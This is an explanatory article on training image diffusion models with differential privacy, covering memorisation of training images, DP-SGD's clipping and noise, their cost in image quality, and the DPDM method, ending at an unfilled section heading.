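# Training image diffusion models with differential privacy: the cost in image quality and what the guarantees are worth

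## Diffusion models, memorised images and differential privacy

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 all work this way. Developers train these models on large collections of pictures, and the models can sometimes reproduce individual training pictures almost exactly. For photographs scraped from the web, that is a copyright problem and sometimes a privacy problem. For hospital scans, it can defeat the purpose of the model, because hospitals often want a generator so they can share artificial images instead of real patients' scans.

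Differential privacy (DP) is the standard method with a provable limit on such leaks. It caps how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in the data. NIST, the US standards institute, describes DP as a relatively mature technology, already used by the Census Bureau and large technology companies, but says it lacks agreed standards. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's advice on how to judge such guarantees. To enforce the cap, a developer has to add random noise during training, which makes the images from a generator worse.

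### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Training works by spoiling pictures and teaching a network to repair them. The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, which is a long list of pixel values. Pick a step number $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and draw a list $n$ of Gaussian random numbers, one for each pixel value. The noisy image is

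$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1{,}000$. On their schedule the picture keeps about 72% of its strength at step 250 and about 0.6% at step 1,000, where only static remains.

A network, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise draws:

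$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,n}\left[\,\|n - n_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce the loss. Some versions predict the clean image instead of the noise, as Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) do in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*. Anyone with the noisy image and the noise can calculate the clean image, so the choice of target changes only how much weight each noise level gets in the average.

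To generate an image, the developer gives the network pure random noise in place of $x_T$. Each step subtracts a share of the predicted noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and moves from $t$ to $t-1$. After 1,000 steps, the result is an image. Text-to-image systems also give the network an encoded caption at every step. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, a separate network first compresses each image to a shorter list of numbers, and all the noising and denoising happens on that list.

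The diffusion noise in this recipe does not protect anyone's privacy. The network sees the same picture many times under different noise, and each time the loss compares its guess with the exact answer. Nothing in the loss discourages copying. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a network which minimised this loss perfectly on a finite training set would reproduce a training image every time it generated one, unless the set grew exponentially with the number of pixels. Real models fall short of that minimum because training stops first or the network is too small to reach it. The practical question is how close a given model gets.

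### Training pictures in the output

At first, diffusion models did not seem to copy their training images closely. Imagen's developers had written that they did not find overfitting to be an issue, and researchers in privacy-sensitive fields were proposing diffusion models as a way to protect the people in real images. In January 2023, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al.) showed that the models do copy training images.

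Carlini et al. (2023) mainly targeted Stable Diffusion, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million captioned images. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, and looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so when many match, the model is probably reproducing a training image. From 175 million generated pictures, they recovered 94 training images under a strict pixel-distance rule and 109 by eye. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

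That is a tiny yield, and the search favoured duplicates. Most of the recovered images occurred at least 100 times in the training set, so we can infer little from the result about pictures that occur only once. The results for Imagen, a model with 2 billion parameters, are more worrying on that point. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues tried, and three of 500 "outliers", pictures unlike anything else in the collection. Each of those three occurred only once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues found none when they ran the same outlier search on Stable Diffusion over 10,000 images. They attribute the gap to Imagen's larger network, smaller dataset and longer training.

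The researchers could study memorisation more closely on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the set, and generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 distinct training pictures, 2.5% of the set. The researchers found the copies by comparing the images with the training data, which an outsider could not do, so the count measures what the models had memorised, not what an attacker would get. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, the count fell to 986, so duplication evidently explains some of the copying at this scale but not most of it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the older kind of image generator, copied less. In a million samples from each model, two published diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, while five published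 GANs reproduced between 49 and 150.

Membership inference is a milder leak than extraction. It attempts to tell whether a given image was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the image, since a model should do better on images it was trained on. A stronger version trains extra models with and without the image and checks which group the target model resembles. Very few training images could be extracted from the CIFAR-10 models, but Nasr and colleagues used the stronger version to recognise 71% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of other images.

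Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained latent diffusion models on heart CT, knee and brain MRI, and chest X-rays. From each model they generated as many images as it had trained on. On average, they counted 37.2% of the training images as memorised and 68.7% of the generated images as copies. The smallest training set had only 242 scans, but the rates were still 32.6% and 54.5% for the X-ray model, which trained on 10,000 images. They identified copies by comparing image summaries from a second network, which is a looser test than pixel distance. At their threshold, about 5% of training images already match a real scan that the model never saw. This inflates the figures somewhat, but not enough to account for them, and the threshold agreed well with manual labels on a sample of pairs. Sharma and Martiniani (2026),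 in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorised images from an early version of Stable Diffusion without prompts, captions or access to the training data. Earlier attacks had relied on some combination of these.

Reassuringly, diffusion models can learn to produce good images well before they start copying their training data. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale face pictures. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps whatever the size of the set. Copying began much later, at roughly 300 steps per training image, so a set ten times larger could be trained on for about ten times as long before copying started. The delay still grew with the set when every model had seen each picture equally often, so repetition was not the cause of the copying. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025)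 reports the same roughly linear growth. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical setups copying would start only after any reasonable training budget was exhausted.

Stopping early may not protect privacy, even with plenty of data, for two reasons. First, these studies measure copying as a share of generated samples, and a low share can hide leaks. The 1,280 CIFAR-10 pictures amount to about one per 800 samples, which would barely register on such a curve. Second, Bonnaire and colleagues saw the loss on training images drop below the loss on unseen images well before any copies appeared. Membership inference exploits that difference, so a model can pass a test for copies and still leak who was in the data. Averages are a poor guide to privacy in any case. Moritz Knolle, who studies medical AI at the Technical University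 of Munich, said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning".

Another option is to change the generation procedure, as *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) does, so that a prompt no longer steers it towards a memorised picture. The paper acknowledges that the memorised information may stay in the network's weights, where someone with a copy of them could still search for it. It also criticises fixes applied during training because they rely, at best, on guesses about which examples a model will memorise, but differential privacy does not need such guesses.

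### The definition

Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 chest X-rays, one of which is Anna's. Call the full set $D$ and the set without Anna's scan $D'$. These are neighbouring datasets: they differ in one record. The hospital trains a generator with a randomised procedure $M$, so that even on the same data two runs give two different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition, under which $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

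$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let $S$ be the set of trained models from which some attacker would conclude that Anna was a patient. Suppose that without her scan, the attacker would wrongly reach this conclusion 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, including her scan can raise that to at most $2.718 \times 1\% + 0.001\%$, or about 2.7%. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so her scan cannot lower the probability by much more than the same factor. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, but it is harder to judge how reassuring a particular value should be.

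Because the bound holds for every set of outcomes, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also covers an attacker who holds the full network weights, knows the training procedure and even controls all the other records. It applies to Anna however unusual her scan is, which an average could not guarantee. The model can still learn what chest X-rays look like in general, since a model trained on $D'$ learns nearly the same thing.

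The $\delta$ is an allowance for failure, and it should be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Course notes from OpenDP, a project that builds open-source DP software, illustrate why with a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it. This procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. Dockhorn and colleagues give the common rule of thumb that $\delta$ should be no larger than $1/n$, but setting $\delta$ to exactly $1/n$ would allow that procedure.

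Researchers define "neighbouring" datasets in two ways. Under add-or-remove, as in Anna's case, one dataset has an extra record. Under replace-one, the datasets are the same size and differ in one record. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private image generators and found both conventions among them, so the same $\varepsilon$ in two papers can represent slightly different guarantees. A record is normally one image, so a patient who contributes five scans gets weaker protection than a patient who contributes one.

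### One step of private training

The obvious way to make a model private is to train it normally and add noise to the finished weights. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one training example can move the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would wreck the model. They put the noise inside the training loop, where each example's influence is easy to limit. The method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. One step goes like this:

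1. Draw a random batch. Each of the $N$ training images enters independently with probability $q = B/N$, so the batch holds about $B$ images.
2. For each image $i$ in the batch, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its own loss. This is the direction in which that one image would move the weights.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds the clipping norm $C$, shrink it to length $C$, and otherwise leave it alone. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
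4. Add up the clipped gradients and add privacy noise, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every coordinate. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by $B$ and update the weights with learning rate $\eta$.

In one line, with $z$ a vector of standard Gaussian noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \sigma C z\right)$$

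The privacy guarantee depends on both clipping and noise. After clipping, adding or removing Anna's scan can move the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is large enough compared with $C$ to blur a shift of that size. For a diffusion model, $g_i$ is the gradient of the squared-error loss above, and the rest of the recipe can stay the same. Getting usable images is harder. Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their own CIFAR-10 models and could not get training to converge.

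A single step reveals very little about Anna, but training takes thousands of steps and the privacy loss accumulates, which DP researchers call composition. The best provable $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps roughly doubles $\varepsilon$. This is because Anna's effect on the weights could at worst point the same way at every step and grow in proportion to $T$, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, leaving a ratio between them that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. A simpler rule adds up the $\varepsilon$ values and the $\delta$ values from every step, but it is too pessimistic and gives a uselessly large total after 10,000 steps.

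Developers track the running total of privacy loss with a procedure called a privacy accountant, and the choice of accountant can greatly change the $\varepsilon$ they report. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a training run with batches that hold 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, which is 100 passes through the data. The best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$ for this run. Their own accountant, which keeps a more detailed record of how the privacy loss is distributed at each step, gave $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$. A stated $\varepsilon$ is a proven upper bound, so a better proof can lower it without any change to the model or the noise.

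Random batches reduce the total privacy loss further. A step can reveal something about Anna's scan only if the scan was in that step's batch. At $q = 0.01$ that happens about once in 100 steps, and the attacker does not know which ones. The privacy loss per step falls roughly in proportion to $q$, which is called amplification by subsampling. This effect depends on the batches being sampled in the way the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues mention that practical code, for efficiency, shuffles the data and splits it into equal batches, while their analysis assumes that each example is included independently at random. Strictly speaking, the $\varepsilon$ then applies to a slightly different algorithm from the one that ran.

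Using a privately trained model causes no further privacy loss after training ends. Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, give the rule, called post-processing: if $M$ is $\varepsilon$-DP, then so is any function $f$ applied to the output of $M$. The rule also holds for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantees. It works because $f$ has no access to Anna's scan except through that output. A hospital can therefore generate ten images from a private model or ten million, publish the weights, or train other systems on the generated images, all under the original guarantee. The rule no longer applies once someone uses the private data again. Gong and colleagues found that several published methods broke the guarantee by using the private test images to choose their best classifier.

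### Two measures of image quality

Papers on private image generation mostly report two numbers. The first is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It uses Inception, an image classifier that had learned from the large ImageNet collection. Feed Inception a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and record its internal features for each. Then summarise each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

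$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. Lower is better, and two sets with identical feature statistics score zero. Heusel and colleagues checked that the score rises steadily as images are blurred, made noisier or covered with black rectangles. Ho and colleagues' model, which had no privacy protection, scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10 when they compared its output with the training images and 5.24 with the test images.

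The second number is downstream accuracy. A researcher has the private model generate labelled images, trains an ordinary classifier on those images alone, and tests it on real images not used in training. If a classifier trained only on artificial X-rays can tell healthy lungs from diseased ones in real X-rays, the artificial images carry the information a hospital would have wanted to share.

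## What clipping and noise do to diffusion training

DP-SGD makes every kind of model worse, but it degrades diffusion models more than image classifiers. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 40-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 from scratch at $\varepsilon = 8$. It labelled 81.4% of the test images correctly, compared with above 95% for a network of that design trained without privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, also from scratch, with a weaker privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$. Its FID was 97.7, compared with about 3 for Ho and colleagues' non-private model. The overall pixel statistics looked right, but the images contained no clear objects.

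Much of the difference probably comes from how many noisy training steps each kind of model needs.

### The length of the noise

The useful part of a DP-SGD update is the average of the clipped gradients. Each clipped gradient has length at most $C$, so the average has length at most about $C$. It reaches that length only if the gradients for all the images in the batch point in the same direction.

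The privacy noise is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, one for each of the network's $d$ parameters. After division by the batch size, each has standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. The squared length of the list is a sum of $d$ squares and averages $d(\sigma C/B)^2$, so the length itself is close to

$$\frac{\sigma\, C \sqrt{d}}{B}$$

Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The network had 4.2 million parameters, the batch size was 4,096 and the noise multiplier was 2.852. The square root of 4.2 million is about 2,049, so the noise had length $2.852 \times 2{,}049 / 4{,}096 \approx 1.43$ times $C$. At every step, the noise was longer than the longest signal the step could possibly contain. Dockhorn and colleagues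 used a smaller network with the same data and batch size, and their multipliers show how fast the problem grows as the privacy level gets stricter:

| MNIST model | Parameters | ε | Noise multiplier | Noise length, in units of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | 4.2 million | 10 | 2.852 | 1.43 |
| Dockhorn and colleagues | 1.75 million | 10 | 2.488 | 0.80 |
| Dockhorn and colleagues | 1.75 million | 1 | 18.28 | 5.9 |
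| Dockhorn and colleagues | 1.75 million | 0.2 | 82.5 | 26.6 |

The length of the noise grows as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Dockhorn and colleagues and De and colleagues both mistakenly write that it grows in proportion to $d$, which is true of the squared length. Going from 1.75 million parameters to 80 million makes the noise about 7 times longer, whereas growth in proportion to $d$ would make it 46 times longer.

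### Why the model learns anyway

The weights don't wander at random even though the noise is longer than the signal, partly because the noise is spread across 4.2 million dimensions. Nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. In the MNIST run, the noise along the gradient's direction had a standard deviation of only $\sigma C/B$, or 0.0007 times $C$.

Sideways noise still does damage wherever the loss is curved. Leave aside clipping and the random choice of batch, and write $g$ for the true gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the loss, on average, by about

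$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left[g^\top H g + \left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 \mathrm{Tr}(H)\right]$$

The first term is the progress and the last is the harm from the noise, which depends on the total curvature over all the parameters. The harm grows as $\eta^2$ and the progress only as $\eta$, so a small enough learning rate always leaves a net gain. However, the model needs more steps at a smaller learning rate.

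Noise also partly cancels over many steps, which helps explain how a run can succeed even when the noise at each step is much larger than the signal. Over the 4,000 steps of the MNIST run, independent noise of length $1.43\,C$ adds up to about $1.43 \times \sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 90$ times $C$. A signal that always pointed the same way would match that total if it were only 0.023 times $C$ long at each step. These figures are only a rough guide, because real gradients change direction as the model learns and both groups used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate of the update.

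### Why steps are scarce

Training for longer does not improve the ratio of signal to noise if $\varepsilon$ is held fixed. Because $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of steps $T$, keeping it fixed means raising the noise multiplier roughly as $\sqrt T$. The accumulated noise then grows as $\sqrt T \times \sqrt T = T$, as fast as a steady signal. Extra steps do let the model recompute its gradient more often as the weights change, so a limit on steps does the most harm to tasks that need many such corrections. Image generation seems to be one of them.

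Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 diffusion model for 800,000 steps at a batch size of 128, while a standard classifier needs fewer than 80,000 steps on the same data. The private MNIST model was trained for 4,000 steps. Training it for 800,000 steps at the same batch size and $\varepsilon$ would require a noise multiplier about 14 times as large, which would make the noise at each step about 20 times $C$. The comparison is a little unfair, since MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10 and the private batches were 32 times larger. The non-private run processed only about six times as many images.

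Developers usually reduce the noise in each step by using larger batches. For a given multiplier, doubling $B$ halves the noise in the average gradient. However, it also doubles each image's chance of being in the batch, so the multiplier has to rise to keep the same $\varepsilon$. When the multiplier is already large, the two effects roughly cancel. When the batch is small, doubling it does reduce the noise overall, because $\varepsilon$ climbs steeply once the multiplier falls to around 1 or below, and a developer therefore cannot lower the multiplier much further however rarely each image is sampled. De and colleagues raised the batch size of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 256 to 4,096 at $\varepsilon = 8$, and validation accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.0%. With a smaller network, accuracy kept rising up to a batch size of 16,384.

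More data helps more reliably. With the batch size fixed, a larger training set makes each image less likely to be in a batch, so the same $\varepsilon$ needs less noise. Dockhorn and colleagues trained the same small architecture on ImageNet, which has over a million images, shrunk to CIFAR-10's resolution. They got an FID of 61.3, better than their 97.7 on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet is far more varied. FIDs on different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the expected direction. A hospital with a few thousand scans cannot add data on this scale.

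### Does a larger network make it worse?

The $\sqrt d$ in the noise suggests using a small network, and Dockhorn and colleagues found that smaller diffusion models performed better. Their models had under 2 million parameters, while the best non-private CIFAR-10 generator at the time had more than 100 million. For classifiers, De and colleagues found that the better depth depended on $\varepsilon$. Their 40-layer network beat their 16-layer one at $\varepsilon = 8$, 81.4% to 79.5%, but the smaller network was slightly ahead at $\varepsilon = 1$, 56.8% to 56.4%.

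The formula for the change in loss is consistent with both results. Extra parameters always lengthen the noise, but they add to the harm only to the extent that they add curvature. If the loss barely depends on most of them, the noise in them is mostly harmless, and a larger network may learn enough more per step to outweigh the added harm. Dockhorn and colleagues offer the noise length as a possible reason for their result but did not test it separately. Memory was another reason their networks were small.

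Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch. DP-SGD needs the length of each image's gradient before it can clip, and the simplest way to get the lengths is to store every gradient. For the 4.2-million-parameter model at a batch size of 4,096, this takes about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An 80-million-parameter model at a batch size of 16,384 would need over 5 terabytes. In Opacus, the software library that Dockhorn and colleagues used, peak memory grew with the square of the batch size. They halved their batches for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, only to fit them on their GPUs.

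Clipping can be done with less memory. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reached batches of 16,384 by processing each batch in pieces, clipping as they went and keeping only the running sum. A technique called ghost clipping also uses less memory. Saving memory in these ways takes engineering and computing time but, unlike reducing the noise, doesn't change the privacy guarantee.

### Clipping bias

The noise averages out to zero, but clipping can change the direction of the average gradient because it shortens some gradients and leaves others alone. Suppose a network has a single weight and the batch has ten images. Nine have a gradient of $+1$ and one has a gradient of $-20$, so the true average is $-1.1$. Clipping with $C = 1$ shrinks the large gradient to $-1$, and the average becomes $+0.8$. The update now moves the weight in the wrong direction for the average loss, though in the right direction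 for nine of the ten images. An unusual image that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so clipping removes most of its influence. The privacy guarantee requires this limit, but it makes rare content harder to learn.

*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the difference between a gradient and its clipped version "clipping noise", and notes that it slows convergence as well as causing bias. A large clipping threshold $C$ leaves the gradients intact, but the privacy noise is proportional to $C$ and overwhelms them. Lowering $C$ reduces the privacy noise but distorts the gradients more, until $C$ is below the length of the shortest gradient. At that point every image contributes a gradient of the same length, and lowering $C$ further only rescales the update, which a higher learning rate can undo.

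De and colleagues note that, in earlier work, a wide range of small values of $C$ gave nearly optimal results if the learning rate was adjusted to match. They conclude that reducing the noise may matter more than reducing the bias. In line with this, Dockhorn and colleagues found that $C = 1$ worked well for diffusion models, that smaller values made little difference, and that much larger ones made the results significantly worse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues set $C$ to 0.001 because the gradients of their diffusion models were usually small. Some newer methods, described in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026), avoid choosing $C$ by dividing each gradient by its own length plus a small constant, so that every image's contribution has a length close to 1.

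Clipping may do more harm to models that generate images from captions or other input, because they have an extra source of large gradients. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models that receive side information, such as the earlier part of a record, through layers that multiply the network's internal signals. Unusual side information occasionally produced a very large gradient in those layers. Under DP-SGD, clipping then shrinks that record's whole gradient, including the parts that were of normal size. When the researchers capped the strength of these layers in ordinary training, the 99th percentile of their gradient lengths fell by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 1.2 for the rest of the network. The experiments used electricity and other time series, but the layers come from an image model, so captions could plausibly cause the same problem.

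### A loss that is already noisy

Diffusion models have another handicap because their loss on a given image, and so the gradient, depends on the randomly drawn step number and diffusion noise, whereas a classifier's loss is fixed for a given image and weights. Ordinary training overcomes this variance by running for a very long time. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues observe that in private training the variance compounds with the privacy noise.

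Clipping makes this randomness more harmful because it applies to the whole gradient, including the random part. Suppose the random part is typically three times as long as the useful part, which all draws share, and at right angles to it. The whole gradient is then $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$ times as long as the useful part. Clipping the gradient to length $C$ leaves a useful part of length about $0.32C$, while the privacy noise stays the same size. Averaging an image's loss over several draws before clipping, known as noise multiplicity, reduces the random part without weakening the privacy guarantee.

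Classifiers have a mild version of the same problem. Developers usually train them on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture. De and colleagues found that the usual method, one random copy per image per step, lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, and they think this is because it adds variance to the gradients. Developers can train a classifier without random crops, but they have to add noise to the images when training a diffusion model because the model is learning to remove it.

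### Runs that failed

In early 2023, it was unclear whether diffusion models could be trained privately on anything much harder than images of digits. Nasr and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 runs that diverged even at $\varepsilon$ around 50, which guarantees very little privacy. Training also failed when they used only clipping or only noise, and they left the causes to future work.

These failures look more like a problem with the training recipe than proof that the task is impossible. Clipping alone also failed, so too much privacy noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. De and colleagues warn that settings from ordinary training can be far from the best ones for DP-SGD, which changes the right batch size, learning rate and number of steps together. Dockhorn and colleagues had already completed a CIFAR-10 run at $\varepsilon = 10$ with a small network, large batches and noise multiplicity,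 though it produced no clear objects. Soon after Nasr and colleagues' result, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reached an FID of 9.8 at the same $\varepsilon$ by starting from a model pretrained on public images. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) reports that diffusion models now give the best results of any generator trained with DP-SGD. GANs are harder to train this way because their training is unstable even without the "noisy and biased gradient conditions" that *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) attributes to DP-SGD.

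Training can collapse even from a good starting point. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SAPF*, privately adapted Stable Diffusion to CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$ by training small add-on matrices in all of its attention layers, which relate different parts of the image to each other and to the caption. The FID was 384.3, and a classifier trained on the output was right 13.3% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they trained no matrices in the middle layers of the network, the FID fell to 31.3 and the accuracy rose to 69.7%. Without privacy, the figures were 12.9 and 82.4%.

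DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every trained parameter, however small its gradient. Gong and colleagues measured the ratio of noise to gradient in each layer and found it high in the middle layers, where the noise apparently ruined the whole model. Loosening the guarantee from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $\varepsilon = 10$ did not help. With all the attention layers included, the FID was 366.0 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 10$.

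## Training a private diffusion model from scratch

In 2022, Dockhorn and colleagues trained the first diffusion models with a sound privacy guarantee. They also proved that DPGEN, an earlier method, lacks the privacy guarantee claimed for it. Their own method, DPDM, uses no public images. It is DP-SGD with a few changes to suit diffusion models, and later work has kept most of them. *DP-DocLDM* (2025), for example, uses the same training loop to adapt latent diffusion models to images of documents.

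### Why not a GAN?

In 2022 most private image generators were GANs, which train two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. GANs are unstable to train and tend to end up producing only a few images that fool the discriminator, a problem called mode collapse. Dockhorn and colleagues expected clipping and privacy noise to make both problems worse. A diffusion model has a simpler training objective, which is to minimise a squared error.

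They also argue that a denoiser has an easier task than a GAN's generator, because it makes one small correction at a time instead of producing a whole image at once. To check this, they trained one network of each kind, each with about 265,000 parameters, on a toy dataset of points on a plane drawn from nine clusters. They measured how sharply each network's output changed when its input changed slightly. The denoiser was much smoother than the GAN's generator, and also smoother than the diffusion model's full 100-step generation process. Smoother functions generally need smaller networks and are easier to learn, which helps when privacy limits the number of training steps.

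I̶n̶ two dimensions and without privacy noise, this is only suggestive.

 A smooth denoiser may still take many noisy steps to learn, so the argument needs results on real images to back it up.

### The training loop

DPDM leaves the picture at full strength and adds noise on top, where Ho and colleagues fade the picture as the noise grows. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. The standard deviation of the diffusion noise, written $s$ here, runs from 0.002, which nobody could see, to 80, which drowns the picture completely. One training step goes like this:

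1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ images, as in any DP-SGD run.
2. For each image $x_i$ in the batch, draw $K$ noise levels $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iK}$ and $K$ lists of Gaussian random numbers $n_{i1}, \dots, n_{iK}$, and make $K$ noisy copies of the image.
3. Run the denoiser $D_\theta$ on every copy and average the squared errors, with a weight $\lambda(s)$ for each noise level:

$$\tilde l_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda(s_{ik})\,\big\|D_\theta(x_i + s_{ik} n_{ik},\, s_{ik}) - x_i\big\|^2$$

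4. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of this average and clip it to length $C$.
5. Sum, add privacy noise and divide by $B$ as usual, and pass the result to the Adam optimiser.

Ordinary diffusion training uses $K = 1$, without clipping or privacy noise. Dockhorn and colleagues introduced noise multiplicity, which means using a larger $K$.

On MNIST, Dockhorn and colleagues used $K = 32$, batches of 4,096 and 300 passes through the data. This took only about 4,400 steps, but each step ran the network on about 131,000 noisy images. In total the network processed 576 million, more than five times as many as in Ho and colleagues' non-private CIFAR-10 run. Computing time grows in proportion to $K$. Training on eight GPUs took about a day for MNIST and four days for CelebA. Dockhorn and colleagues think the extra computation is worthwhile, because in private training the privacy budget usually runs out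 before the computing budget does.

### Why the extra copies cost no privacy

It may seem that using Anna's scan 32 times in a step should reveal more about her than using it once. The proof that it doesn't is short. Take a batch $b$ without her scan and the same batch with it. The two averages of clipped gradients differ by a single term:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i \in b}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathrm{clip}_C(g_{\text{Anna}})\Big) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in b}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)\right\| = \frac{1}{B}\big\|\mathrm{clip}_C(g_{\text{Anna}})\big\| \le \frac{C}{B}$$

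This maximum change is the sensitivity of the step. All 32 copies feed into one gradient, and clipping limits its length to $C$. This bound does not depend on the number of copies, $K$, so the privacy noise can stay the same. The privacy accounting depends only on the noise multiplier, the chance that an image enters a batch and the number of steps.

The copies have to share one clipped gradient. If the developer treated them as 32 separate training examples, Anna's data could change the sum by up to $32C$, and the noise would have to be 32 times larger.

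Clipping each copy separately and then averaging would be just as private, but it would lose most of the benefit. In the earlier example, the random part of a gradient is three times as long as the useful part. Clipping a single copy leaves a useful part of length about $0.32C$, and averaging 32 such clipped gradients does not lengthen it. Averaging before clipping shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, from 3 to about 0.53 times the length of the useful part. The whole gradient is then $\sqrt{1 + 0.53^2} \approx 1.13$ times as long as the useful part, so clipping leaves a useful part of about $0.88C$, which is 2.8 times as long as before, with the same privacy noise.

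The same arithmetic implies diminishing returns from adding copies. The useful part is already about $0.69C$ with eight copies, and more copies can't raise it above $C$.

### What the extra copies bought

Dockhorn and colleagues varied $K$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The accuracies are for a small convolutional network, a standard image classifier, trained on the generated images.

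| $K$ | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% | 61.1 | 77.0% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 | 77.4% |
| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 | 78.8% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |

On MNIST, the FID fell by more than half, and the gains had nearly stopped by $K = 32$. The FID fell much less on Fashion-MNIST, and most of that drop came from the second copy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on either dataset, so the extra copies seem to help mainly with how the images look.

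### Which noise levels to train on

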